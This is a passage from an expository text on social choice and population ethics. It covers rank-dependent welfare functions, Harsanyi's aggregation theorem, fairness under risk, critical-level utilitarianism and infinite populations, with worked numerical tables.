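If the ordering also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, the weights never increase from worst-off to best-off.

These are the premises of Maskin's theorem, except that the independence axiom is weaker. With full independence, only the unweighted sum satisfies them. Someone who accepts all the other premises but wants to give priority to the worse-off must therefore reject independence in just those cases where an unconcerned person changes position.

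The proof is also close to Maskin's. By anonymity, we only need to rank sorted vectors, and Wakker's theorem represents that ranking by a sum with one function for each position. A common change of unit and zero leaves a sorted vector sorted, so each function satisfies the same equation as Maskin's g and must be a straight line. The slopes of these lines are the weights, and strict Pareto makes them all positive. Anonymity can't make them equal, because swapping two people's utilities doesn't change the sorted vector.

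If the weight for some position were smaller than the weight for the next one up, a small transfer from the higher position to the lower would reduce the score, which Pigou-Dalton excludes. Ebert assumed at least three people, but d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the theorem also holds for two. With two people, it covers the rule that adds twice the lower utility to the higher one.

Economists had used rank-dependent functions before Ebert's theorem. *Social welfare, inequality, and poverty when needs differ* traces them to work by Farhad Mehran in 1976 and then by David Donaldson, John Weymark and Menahem Yaari. The best-known example multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient. For three people, the coefficient is the sum of the gaps divided by three times the total, so the function subtracts a third of the gaps instead of a quarter and gives the weights 5, 3 and 1.

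The weights can be used together with a concave g. Ebert's theorem excludes one only because it assumes invariance to both unit and zero. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, combine the two, so that a planner can choose separately how much low incomes matter and how much low rank matters. For example, the square root alone weights small gains for A and B in P by 3 to 1. Adding the weights 3, 2 and 1 makes the ratio 6 to 1 if C is worse off than both, and 9 to 1 if C is between them.

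### How C changes the exchange between A and B

Suppose A's utility rises from 1 to 2 and B's falls from 9 to 7. Under the rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1, the result depends on C's position:

| C's utility | C's position | Weights of A and B | A's gain | B's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below both | 2:1 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 5 | between them | 3:1 | 3 | 2 | better |
| 10 | above both | 3:2 | 3 | 4 | worse |

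The same change is neutral, good or bad depending on someone who has no stake in it.

This pattern arises because the rule is equivalent to the total minus a quarter of the sum of the gaps between each pair. If C is between A and B, an extra unit for A brings A closer to both of the others and is worth 1.5, while an extra unit for B takes B further from both and is worth only 0.5. If C is above both, a unit for B widens the gap with A but narrows the gap with C by the same amount, so it is worth 1. If C is below both, a unit for A is worth 1, because it narrows the gap with B but widens the gap with C.

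Other weights change the ratios. With weights 6, 2 and 1, a unit for A counts twice as much as a unit for B if C is below both, six times as much if C is between them, and three times as much if C is above both. These weights suit someone who cares more about inequality among the poor than among the rich. With weights 4, 2 and 1, a unit for A counts twice as much as a unit for B whether C is below both or above both, but four times as much if C is between them.

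With positive weights, C is irrelevant only if the ratios w2:w3, w1:w3 and w1:w2 all equal the same number r. Since w1/w3 is the product of w1/w2 and w2/w3, r must equal r × r, so r is 1 and the weights are equal. The utilitarian sum is therefore the only rank-dependent sum with positive weights that satisfies independence.

The effect can be much larger with more people. Take a society of 1,000 with weights from 1,000 for the worst-off down to 1 for the best-off. A and B are at 1 and 9, and a choice affects only them:

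| The other 998 people | Weight of A's utility relative to B's |
|---|---|
| All worse off than A | 2 to 1 |
| All between A and B | 1,000 to 1 |
| All better off than B | 1,000 to 999 |

An egalitarian can defend even this by appealing to how A and B compare with everyone else. If everyone else is between A and B, then A is uniquely deprived and B uniquely privileged. If everyone else is above 9, both are near the bottom, and the difference between them may seem less important. But A's and B's lives are the same in every row. A planner would have to tell A that a small gain to A justifies almost any loss to B, and then withdraw this on learning that other people are richer.

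The planner can limit the effect by making the weights less unequal. If the worst-off position has twice the weight of the best-off, a unit for A never counts for more than two units for B, whatever the others have. But this also limits how much priority the worse-off can receive. Within this family, a stronger concern for rank gives unaffected people more influence over the result.

If a rank-dependent rule covers everyone who has ever lived, a discovery about how well ancient Egyptians lived could change the weights of A and B today. Parfit argued in another context that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies his point to rank-dependent rules with a fixed population. Egalitarians may answer that inequality matters only among people who live at the same time, or in the same society. They then have to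 say exactly whom to count, and Moulin's argument for independence is based on the difficulty of doing so.

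## The axioms when outcomes are uncertain

A planner who chooses a policy rarely knows exactly how well off it will leave each person. Suppose the result depends on which of several possible states of the world is actual, and everyone agrees on the probabilities of those states. A prospect assigns a utility vector to each state. The axioms apply to rankings of utility vectors, not of prospects, so the planner has to combine them with some treatment of risk. There are two natural ways to do this.

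Under the ex post method, the planner calculates social welfare in each state and then averages it over the states. Under the ex ante method, the planner averages each person's utility over the states and then applies the welfare function to these expected utilities.

d'Aspremont and Gevers compare the methods with an example that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. A and B are twins who both start at 0, and a fair coin may decide who gains a unit of utility:

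| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| w | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |

An additive welfare function applied ex post ranks all three prospects equally, however concave g is. In y and z, welfare is g(1) + g(0) whichever way the coin lands. In w, it is either 2g(1) or 2g(0), which also averages to g(1) + g(0).

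Applied ex ante, the same function gives g(1) + g(0) for y and 2g(½) for both z and w, so z and w still tie. If g is strictly concave, both are better than y. With the square root, for example, z and w each score about 1.41 and y scores 1. With the plain sum, all three tie under both methods.

d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that many people would put w first, z second and y last. No mixture of the two additive methods gives this ranking, since both tie z with w. A rank-dependent sum can give it. With weights 2 and 1, the scores are:

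| Method | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ex ante | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

### Diamond's objection

Diamond objected in 1967 to the tie between y and z because B has no chance in y, while tossing a coin gives both people a "fair shake", as Ma and Safra (2017) put it in *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence*. Sen strongly supported the objection.

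Anonymity and statewise dominance together tie y and z under any welfare function, and under leximin too, so the tie doesn't depend on additivity. By anonymity, (0, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 0), so z's outcome is exactly as good as y's however the coin lands. Statewise dominance requires that a prospect be at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, so y and z are equally good.

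*Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* contains a less artificial case. Two children, Albert and Bob, have impaired vision and a utility of 0.8. A stranger can intervene to keep them both there, or let nature take its course. Suppose the possible gain is 0.2 and the possible loss is 0.1:

| Without intervention | First state | Second state | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert may gain or lose | (1, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.85, 0.8) |
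| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | (0.8, 1) | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.9) |

In the first row, the stranger can tell Albert that the risk was worth taking for his own sake. In the second, Albert bears a risk purely for Bob's benefit. In each state, the two rows' outcomes differ at most in who has which utility. An anonymous ex post rule therefore cannot distinguish the rows, however egalitarian it is, but an ex ante rule with a strictly concave g can.

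The ex ante method also has a serious drawback. If tossing the coin uses up a tenth of the prize, the winner gets 0.9 and the expected utilities are (0.45, 0.45). The sum of their square roots is 1.34, still more than the 1 for y. The planner therefore tosses the coin, even though either result is worse than y by the planner's own ranking of outcomes. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the sure-thing principle, which rules out such choices, as an absolutely compelling requirement for serious policy decisions.

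Preferring z also creates a problem of timing. Once the coin has landed heads, the planner can give the prize to A or toss again, which looks just like the original choice between y and z. A planner who preferred z should apparently toss again, and keep tossing forever. The sensible reason to stop is that B has already had a fair chance and lost, but this makes the ranking depend on history, which a list of utilities does not include.

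Defenders of the ex post method have tried to explain the appeal of z without giving it extra value. Ma and Safra report that John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being A. This reply is weak, because an official who always gives the prize to a cousin could equally say that anybody might have been born the cousin. Ma and Safra nevertheless side with Harsanyi on treating accidents of birth and real lotteries alike. They show that a society that strictly prefers fair procedures must reject this and value a real lottery more than an imaginary one over identities.

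A better reply is that y may leave B worse off than the table shows. If being passed over without a chance harms B, then B's utility in y is perhaps −0.2 rather than 0, and z is better even ex post. The harm could be resentment or humiliation, but B would feel neither without finding out how the planner decided. To count B as worse off even then, we need a theory of well-being on which unfair treatment is bad for a person in itself.

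### Broome's two alternatives

Broome distinguishes prioritarians from egalitarians using a pair like z and w. Each person has the same chances in both, but z is certain to produce inequality and w is certain not to. On Broome's account, an egalitarian prefers w, while a prioritarian must be indifferent because a unit for A is worth the same whether or not B gets one too.

However, a planner can rank outcomes by an additive function and still prefer w. Fleurbaey's proposal is to average the representative utility of each state, meaning the level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, give axioms for a rule of this form. When everyone counts equally, the representative utility of a state with n people is

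g⁻¹([g(u1) + ... + g(un)] / n).

With the square root, (1, 0) has a representative utility of ¼, so y and z both score ¼, while w scores ½, the average of 1 and 0. Within any one state, this rule ranks vectors as the sum of square roots does, so it satisfies independence of unconcerned individuals whenever outcomes are certain.

Independence fails once there is risk. Compare w with a certain 0.4 each for A and B, and add C, whose utility is the same in both prospects and in both states:

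| C's utility | A and B face w | A and B get 0.4 each | Better prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.18 | w |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.02 | the certain 0.4 |

C has no stake in the choice and bears no risk, yet changing C's level reverses the choice. Someone who accepts independence because unaffected people should be irrelevant has no obvious reason to make an exception for risky choices. Without one, they cannot justify preferring w in this way.

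### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

So far, we have assumed an additive function and asked how to use it under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, instead derived additivity from assumptions about risk.

Expected utility theory requires a ranking of prospects to be complete, transitive and continuous in the probabilities. It also requires that x be at least as good as y if and only if a lottery between x and any third prospect is at least as good as the same lottery with y in place of x. Decision theorists call this axiom independence, but we call it the mixing axiom to avoid confusion with independence of unconcerned individuals. A ranking that meets these conditions has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, a scale on which the better prospect always has the higher expected utility.

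Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's premises as follows:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of prospects also satisfies expected utility theory.
- Ex ante Pareto: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good socially, and it is better if it is also better for someone.

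The social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Harsanyi's original Pareto premise covered only indifference. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, he later called it the "individualism postulate".

None of the premises mentions unconcerned individuals, but independence follows from them. Return to P = (1, 9, c) and Q = (4, 4, c), and put each into a coin toss, assuming that every utility vector is possible:

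| Outcome if heads | Outcome if tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| P with c = 0: (1, 9, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | (0.5, 4.5, 5) |
| Q with c = 0: (4, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | (2, 2, 5) |
| P with c = 10: (1, 9, 10) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 4.5, 5) |
| Q with c = 10: (4, 4, 10) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 5) |

By the mixing axiom, the lotteries in the top two rows are ranked the same way as P and Q when C has 0, and those in the bottom two rows the same way as P and Q when C has 10. Each lottery in the top pair gives each person the same expected utility as the corresponding lottery in the bottom pair, so by ex ante Pareto the two pairs are ranked the same way. The ranking of P and Q therefore can't depend on C's level.

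The premises also make the sum linear. Let W be society's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for each vector. A fair coin toss between u and v gives everyone an expected utility halfway between their utilities in u and v, so it is exactly as good as the halfway vector for certain. W at the halfway vector must then be the average of W(u) and W(v), and other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. W therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. A's weight is how much W rises when A's utility goes from 0 to 1.

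If the Pareto premise covers only indifference, weights can be zero or negative. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) use strict Pareto to make all the weights positive and anonymity to make them equal. For example, anonymity makes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) equally good, so A and B must have the same weight. Unlike the additive theorem, this argument works for two people.

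d'Aspremont and Mongin also connect the result to the measurement of utility. Mixing two vectors with the same third vector shrinks every difference by the same factor and shifts each person's level by that person's own amount. For utility vectors, the mixing axiom is therefore equivalent to invariance under a common change of unit and a separate change of zero for each person. That invariance led to the plain sum earlier, but it seemed to rest on an odd assumption about what we can know. Harsanyi's premises support it with a claim about rational choice under risk.

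Diamond rejected that claim. Let y′ be the prospect in which B always gets the unit. Anonymity implies that y and y′ are equally good. Since z is a coin toss between them, the mixing axiom implies that z is no better than either. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* generalizes the conflict by showing that even very weak preferences for fair chances are inconsistent with the mixing axiom.

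The weights are also hard to interpret, because a person's preferences over prospects determine their utility function only up to its unit and zero. If we double person A's utility numbers and halve A's weight, the social ranking stays the same, so equal weights mean nothing until we have chosen comparable scales. Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights could depend on the very utility functions they multiply, in which case the formula isn't utilitarian. d'Aspremont and Mongin answer this objection by fixing people's preferences, letting their utility numbers vary, and requiring the social ranking to depend only on those numbers. The weights are then the same for every choice of scale. But doubling A's numbers can now change the ranking, so someone still has to decide which numbers are right. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this a "momentous and thorny task", and note that Harsanyi's model doesn't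 show how to do it.

### What a prioritarian must reject

A prioritarian may try to avoid the theorem by denying that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being. Sen and John Weymark raised this objection. Suppose the better prospect for a person is the one with the higher expected square root of well-being. Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of square roots of well-being. It ranks P and Q as equally good and looks prioritarian.

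Greaves replies that words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise with the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and the dispute is largely about words. This defends Harsanyi well against the charge of confusing two quantities, but the prioritarian's problem remains however we use the words. Let h be the function of well-being whose expected value determines how good a prospect is for a person. Harsanyi's premises and anonymity together imply that g equals h, up to the choice of unit and zero. Prioritarians want g to be more concave than h, because they think a benefit to someone badly off has moral weight beyond its value to that person.

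So they have to give up a premise, and which one depends on how they treat risk. Let h be well-being itself and g the square root, and compare z with a certain 0.3 for each twin:

| Method | z | 0.3 each | Choice | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 1 | 1.10 | 0.3 each | Ex ante Pareto |
| Ex ante | 1.41 | 1.10 | z | Expected utility for society |

The ex post prioritarian chooses to give each twin 0.3, although z gives each an expected 0.5. The ex ante prioritarian respects the twins' expected interests here, but will also toss the coin even though doing so wastes a tenth of the prize.

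Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto on the ground that a planner should decide as they would with full information. The planner in the table knows that z will leave one twin with 1 and the other with 0. Learning which twin will get 1 would not change the planner's preference for 0.3 each, so it seems strange to choose z merely because the planner doesn't know yet. The argument doesn't extend to Anandi, the patient from the last section who needs treatment before anyone knows how severe her impairment will be. A planner with full information would choose one treatment if the impairment were severe and the other if it were slight, so there is no single fully informed choice to follow. Ex post prioritarians therefore have a good reason to override people's expected interests when somebody is certain to lose out, but a much weaker one when only Anandi is at risk.

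Grant and colleagues give one set of axioms for summing transformed expected utilities and another for averaging representative utilities. They show that only utilitarians satisfy both sets. The result assumes at least three people and some conditions on how varied their preferences are.

### Dominance over states and over people

Harsanyi's premises are strong, since many people doubt that either individuals or societies must maximize expected utility. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, replace them with weaker ones. Their first theorem covers a fixed population of at least three people and a finite number of equally likely states. It assumes a transitive ranking of prospects that satisfies five conditions:

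- Completeness for sure prospects: the planner can compare any two outcomes when there is no risk.
- Social statewise dominance: a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state.
- Individual stochastic dominance: a prospect is at least as good as another if, for every person and every utility level, the chance of ending up at or below that level is no greater. It is better if that chance is smaller for some person at some level.
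- Continuity, for outcomes without risk.
- Compensation: for every outcome and every person, there is an equally good outcome in which everyone else has 0.

The planner must then rank prospects by the average over states of gA(uA) + gB(uB) + gC(uC), where gA, gB and gC are increasing functions. If an impartiality axiom such as anonymity is added, the three functions must be the same.

The separability comes from individual stochastic dominance, working together with statewise dominance. Suppose a planner violates independence, as the rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1 does, by ranking P above Q when C has 10 and Q above P when C has 0. Consider two prospects:

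| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| R | (1, 9, 10) | (4, 4, 0) |
| S | (4, 4, 10) | (1, 9, 0) |

R is better than S whichever way the coin lands, so it is better by statewise dominance. But in both prospects A has an even chance of 1 or 4, B of 4 or 9, and C of 0 or 10. Individual stochastic dominance therefore makes R and S equally good, which is a contradiction.

This proof uses only a small part of individual dominance, the part that Gustafsson and colleagues call Anteriority. Under Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if each person faces the same chances in both. Neither Anteriority nor statewise dominance is enough alone. Averaging the rank-dependent sum over states satisfies statewise dominance, and applying the sum to people's expected utilities satisfies Anteriority, but both methods violate independence.

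R and S differ only in which people are well off at the same time. Anteriority makes that difference irrelevant, so it also makes z and w equally good. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the objection to the economist Roger Myerson. The theorem therefore won't persuade an egalitarian who already prefers w to accept independence. It has more force against someone who finds z and w equally good but still wants C's level to affect the choice between P and Q, because they must give up statewise dominance.

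Once welfare is additive in each state, the other premises let us collect everything in a single state. Take a coin toss between (1, 9, 0) and (4, 4, 0), and let g be the plain sum to keep the numbers simple:

| Heads | Tails | Why it is as good as the row above |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | |
| (10, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) | The totals in each state are the same |
| (10, 8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B still has an even chance of 0 or 8 |
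| (18, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | The totals in each state are the same |

We can reduce every prospect in this way to one number for A in one state, and that number depends only on the sum over all people and states. Compensation guarantees that the steps are possible. It is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it rules out any g with an upper limit. If g(z) = −e^(−0.2z), for example, no gain for A alone, with B and C at 0, could be as good as everyone having 10.

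Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't make g linear. Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto condition requires society to prefer z to giving each twin 0.3, because z gives both twins a higher expected utility. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two, since z gives each twin a greater chance of both 0 and 1. An ex post prioritarian can therefore accept all five conditions, provided that g has no upper limit.

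Gustafsson and colleagues weaken individual dominance further in a second theorem, where the set of people who exist can differ between states. The new condition applies only if the same rearrangement of states works for everyone who is certain to exist. Turning w into z means swapping heads and tails for B but not for A, so the condition alone doesn't imply that w and z are equally good. Neither does any other single premise of the theorem, but together the premises do.

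## Populations that change in size or are infinite

So far we have assumed that the same people exist in every outcome. But many choices, from housing policy to war, affect how many people are ever born, so we need to compare utility vectors of different lengths. Each number in a vector measures how good a person's whole life is for them. By convention, 0 stands for a neutral life, which is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it than a life without any experiences. Someone who never exists in an outcome has no number in its vector, rather than a 0.

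Blackorby and colleagues extend independence of unconcerned individuals to these comparisons. For any utility vectors u, v and w, whatever their lengths,

u is at least as good as v exactly when (u, w) is at least as good as (v, w).

The people in w exist in both outcomes and have the same utility in both. The axiom lets us ignore them even if u contains more people than v.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average utility. When two outcomes have the same number of people, the higher average is also the higher total, so the rule satisfies independence for any fixed population. It violates the extended axiom. Suppose A, B and C exist whatever we do, and we can add a fourth person, D, with utility 5:

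| Utility of A, B and C | Average without D | Average with D | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 1 | 2 | with D |
| 10 each | 10 | 8.75 | without D |

D's birth doesn't affect the other three people, but their welfare level determines whether the rule counts the birth as an improvement. If all three are at −10, the rule even favours adding someone at −5, whose life is worse than having no experiences at all.

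### The Egyptology objection

If the average covers everyone who ever lives, a couple deciding whether to have a child must find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The child may raise the average if the Egyptians were miserable and lower it if they flourished. Parfit made his remark about Egyptology in this context. The objection itself dates from 1981, according to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023).

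Extended independence avoids the problem, but it is much stronger than the objection requires. Tarsney and colleagues describe an egalitarian who objects only to inequality between people in a morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of one political community. This egalitarian might think it wrong to create someone whose life would be slightly good but much worse than their neighbours' lives. That view violates the extended axiom because it takes account of the neighbours' utilities, which the choice doesn't change. One may reject the view, but the neighbours are not irrelevant in the way the Egyptians are. The objection therefore supports independence only from people who have no such relationship with anyone the choice affects.

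One proposed repair calculates a separate average for each birth cohort, then adds up the averages. The Egyptians then no longer count in our decisions, but they still count in those of a woman in ancient Mesoamerica who was born in the same year as some of them and could never have heard of Egypt.

The repair also has a worse problem. Suppose three people have utilities 11, 21 and 31, and a change costs each of them one unit and delays the birth of the second:

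| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 21 and 31, average 26 | 30, average 30 |
| Second cohort | 11, average 11 | 10 and 20, average 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

The score rises even though the same people exist and all of them are worse off. We also can't divide people by their relationships instead of their birth dates. Even if we have no morally significant relationship with the Egyptians, a chain of such relationships may connect us to them, so the relationships don't sort people into separate groups.

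### A critical level

To derive a formula from the extended axiom, we must also assume that, for at least one population, there is a level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. This rules out, for example, a rule that always prefers more people, however bad their lives are.

Call that population u* and that level k. The same k then works for every other population u:

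1. (u*, k) ~ u*, by assumption.
2. (u, u*, k) ~ (u, u*), because extended independence lets us add the people in u to both sides.
3. (u, k) ~ u, because it also lets us remove the people in u*.

The number k is called the critical level. Strict Pareto implies there is only one, since adding a person at a higher level is better than adding one at k.

For each population size of three or more, the fixed-population theorem gives a sum in which one function is applied to everyone's utility. Extended independence makes this function, g, the same for every size. Adding two unaffected people to a society of three must not change the ranking of the first three people's utility distributions, so the functions for three and five people must represent the same ranking and can differ only in unit and zero point.

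To compare populations of different sizes, we add people at level k to the smaller one until the sizes match. This doesn't change how good it is. For example, let g be the plain sum and k be 2. To compare (1, 9, 5) with (8, 8), we extend the second to (8, 8, 2), which has the larger total, 18 to 15. In general, we rank populations by

[g(u1) − g(k)] + ... + [g(un) − g(k)].

Blackorby and colleagues prove that these are the only anonymous orderings that satisfy continuity, strict Pareto, extended independence and the assumption about k. Total utilitarianism is the case where g is the plain sum and k is 0.

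With a critical level, the choice of zero on the utility scale also matters. Maskin's theorem assumed that adding the same constant to everyone's utility never changes a ranking. If that held here, adding 1 to every number in (u, k) ~ u would make k + 1 a critical level too, but there can be only one. So no rule satisfies this invariance axiom, extended independence and the other axioms together. If we keep the invariance axiom and require independence only within each population size, some further axioms give us average utilitarianism.

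The choice between averages and a critical level therefore depends partly on whether some level of well-being is special. Blackorby and colleagues suggest fixing two such levels for everyone, with 0 for a neutral life and 1 for an excellent one. Fixing these levels also makes people's scales comparable, provided we can tell when two very different people each have an excellent life.

### How high the critical level should be

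If k is 0 or negative, then for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living. For example, when k is 0, 200,000 people at 0.01 have a total of 2,000, while ten people at 100 have only 1,000. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues consider it unacceptable and recommend a positive k. If k is 1, for example, each of the 200,000 people lowers the total by 0.99.

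But a positive k makes it bad to create someone whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below k. With k = 1, ten people at −100 score −1,010 and the 200,000 people at 0.01 score −198,000, so the 200,000 lives worth living rank far below the ten miserable ones. This seems no less repugnant than the conclusion that a positive k avoids.

Some philosophers replace k with a range of levels. One outcome is then at least as good as another with a different number of people only if it is at least as good for every k in the range. With a range from 0 to 2, adding someone at level 1 makes the outcome better if k is 0 and worse if k is 2, so the two outcomes can't be compared. This keeps extended independence, because unaffected people still cancel out for each k, but it gives up completeness.

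Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, show that two versions of this idea, which many writers treat as equivalent, can give different verdicts at the ends of the range. Suppose 2 is the highest value in the range, and we add someone at exactly 2. Adding them is at least as good as not adding them for every k in the range, and strictly better for every k below 2. Under the version above, the addition is therefore an improvement. The other version requires the outcome to be strictly better for every k, so under that version the two outcomes are incomparable.

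### When most people are unaffected

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that violating extended independence often makes little practical difference. If enough people are unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism and many other non-additive rules rank the options almost exactly as some additive rule does.

The argument is simple for averages. Suppose N people exist whatever we do, with an average utility of 3, and we add m people whose utilities total s. The average changes by

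(3N + s)/(N + m) − 3 = (s − 3m)/(N + m).

The numerator is the sum of u − 3 over the new people, which is their value under a critical level of 3. The denominator depends on how many people we add, but as N grows, this matters less and less. Suppose we can add either one person at 10 or 100 people at 4. The numerators are 7 and 100:

| Unaffected people | Change with one person at 10 | Change with 100 people at 4 | Better option |
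|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | average is 10 | average is 4 | one person |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | one person |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 100 people |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 100 people |

With seven or more unaffected people, the average always agrees with the critical-level rule. The number needed depends on the options, and no single number is enough for all of them.

The same thing happens with concern for inequality. One of the rules that Tarsney and Thomas study subtracts from total utility a multiple of the average gap between two people, scaled up by the size of the population. Suppose the multiple is a quarter and a very large unaffected population has 3 each. A person at level z then contributes approximately

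g(z) = z − |z − 3|/2.

This function is concave, with a slope of 1.5 below 3 and 0.5 above it, so the rule behaves like prioritarianism. For A and B in the running example, g adds up to 6 in P and 7 in Q, so Q is better. C's level hardly matters, because C is only one person among very many. But if the unaffected people all have 10 instead of 3, g becomes a straight line for everyone below 10, and P is better. The unaffected people together therefore still determine the shape of g, although each of them has almost no influence. The result shows that a planner who has estimated how the unaffected population lives can use an additive formula for everyone else. Because the planner still needs that estimate, the result doesn't answer the Egyptology objection.

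A rule that discounts by rank can behave much more strangely. Suppose we multiply the lowest utility by 0.9, the second lowest by 0.9², the third by 0.9³, and so on. With 86 or more unaffected people at 100, the rule ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes last and gets a tiny weight. The same holds for any number in place of 1,000 if the unaffected population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas show that as this population grows, the rule approaches a version of leximin instead of a sum.

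### How large the unaffected population is

At most about 10 billion people are alive now, and about 100 billion have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, and estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if we weight each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the past population is equivalent to about 10^13 present humans.

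These numbers matter most for choices that affect whether future people exist. Suppose the 10 billion people alive now each have a welfare level of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create 100 billion new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so average utilitarianism favours helping the living. If there are also 10^13 unaffected lives with an average welfare of 0, the averages are about 0.002 and 0.016, so it favours creating the new people.

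Tarsney and Thomas make a similar calculation for a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future lives. They ask how much average utility the present generation should give up per unit of reduction in the probability of the catastrophe. They assume that this probability is one half, that present people have 1 and future people would have 2, and that the unaffected population averages 0:

| Rule | Unaffected population | Units of average utility per unit of probability |
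|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 2 |
| Average | 10^13 | about 4,000 |
| Average | 10^20 | about 20 million |
| Critical level of 0 | any | 20 million |

At 4,000, reducing the probability by one in 10,000 is worth about 0.4 units for everyone alive. The middle row shows that 10^13 unaffected lives aren't enough for full agreement with the additive rule when the future population is much larger than that.

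This agreement may be unwelcome to supporters of average utilitarianism, who value the rule partly because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. When the unaffected population is large, the rule implies a version of that conclusion. If more than 200,000 unaffected people average 0, adding 200,000 people at 0.01 raises the average by more than adding ten people at 100. And if the unaffected people have good lives, adding many people whose lives are worth living can lower the average by more than adding a few who suffer. Average utilitarianism can have either problem, depending on how the unaffected people live, whereas an additive rule has only one of them, depending on whether k is positive.

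One could try to avoid the problems with the Egyptians and the prehistoric mammals by averaging welfare only over people whom our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that planners at different times would then work against each other. Suppose an earlier planner must create either a person with welfare 0, who will be dead when a later planner chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live after that choice. The later planner must create either three people at 5 or one at 6, and counts only people who live after the choice.

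If the earlier planner creates the person at 0, the later planner ignores that life and picks the one person at 6, because an average of 6 is better than 5. If the earlier planner creates the person at −1, the later planner picks the three people at 5, because an average of 3.5 is better than 2.5. The earlier planner counts everyone, so the averages are 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, and the earlier planner creates the miserable person at −1. Both planners would have preferred a person at 0 and three people at 5 to this outcome.

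### Infinite populations

If the future never ends, or the universe contains infinitely many inhabited planets, the utility vector has infinitely many entries. Adding them may then give an infinite total for every option. Anonymity causes problems even if we don't add utilities.

Number people by all the integers, positive and negative. Give 1 to everyone numbered above 0 and 0 to everyone else, then shift the utilities by one place:

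| Person | ... | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| After the shift | ... | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

Each person now has what the next person had before, so the second vector is a permutation of the first. Full anonymity, which covers every permutation, makes them equally good. But only person 0's utility has changed, from 0 to 1, so the second vector is better by strict Pareto. The contradiction involves a single pair of vectors, so giving up completeness, transitivity or continuity doesn't remove it. It can't arise in a finite population, because rearranging finitely many numbers leaves their total the same, while a Pareto improvement raises it.

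Whether to weaken full anonymity or strict Pareto depends on what the numbering means. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies change who will be born. Person 0 under one policy then needn't be the same individual as person 0 under another, and there is no natural way to match them up. In that case, nobody in the table has gained anything, and the argument for strict Pareto no longer applies. But if the same people exist in both outcomes and we have cured person 0 of a painful illness, it is very hard to deny that the world is better, so full anonymity seems to be the axiom to weaken.

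### Finite anonymity

The usual weakening of anonymity, called finite anonymity, allows only permutations that move finitely many people. Any such permutation is a finite series of swaps between two people, whereas the shift moves everybody.

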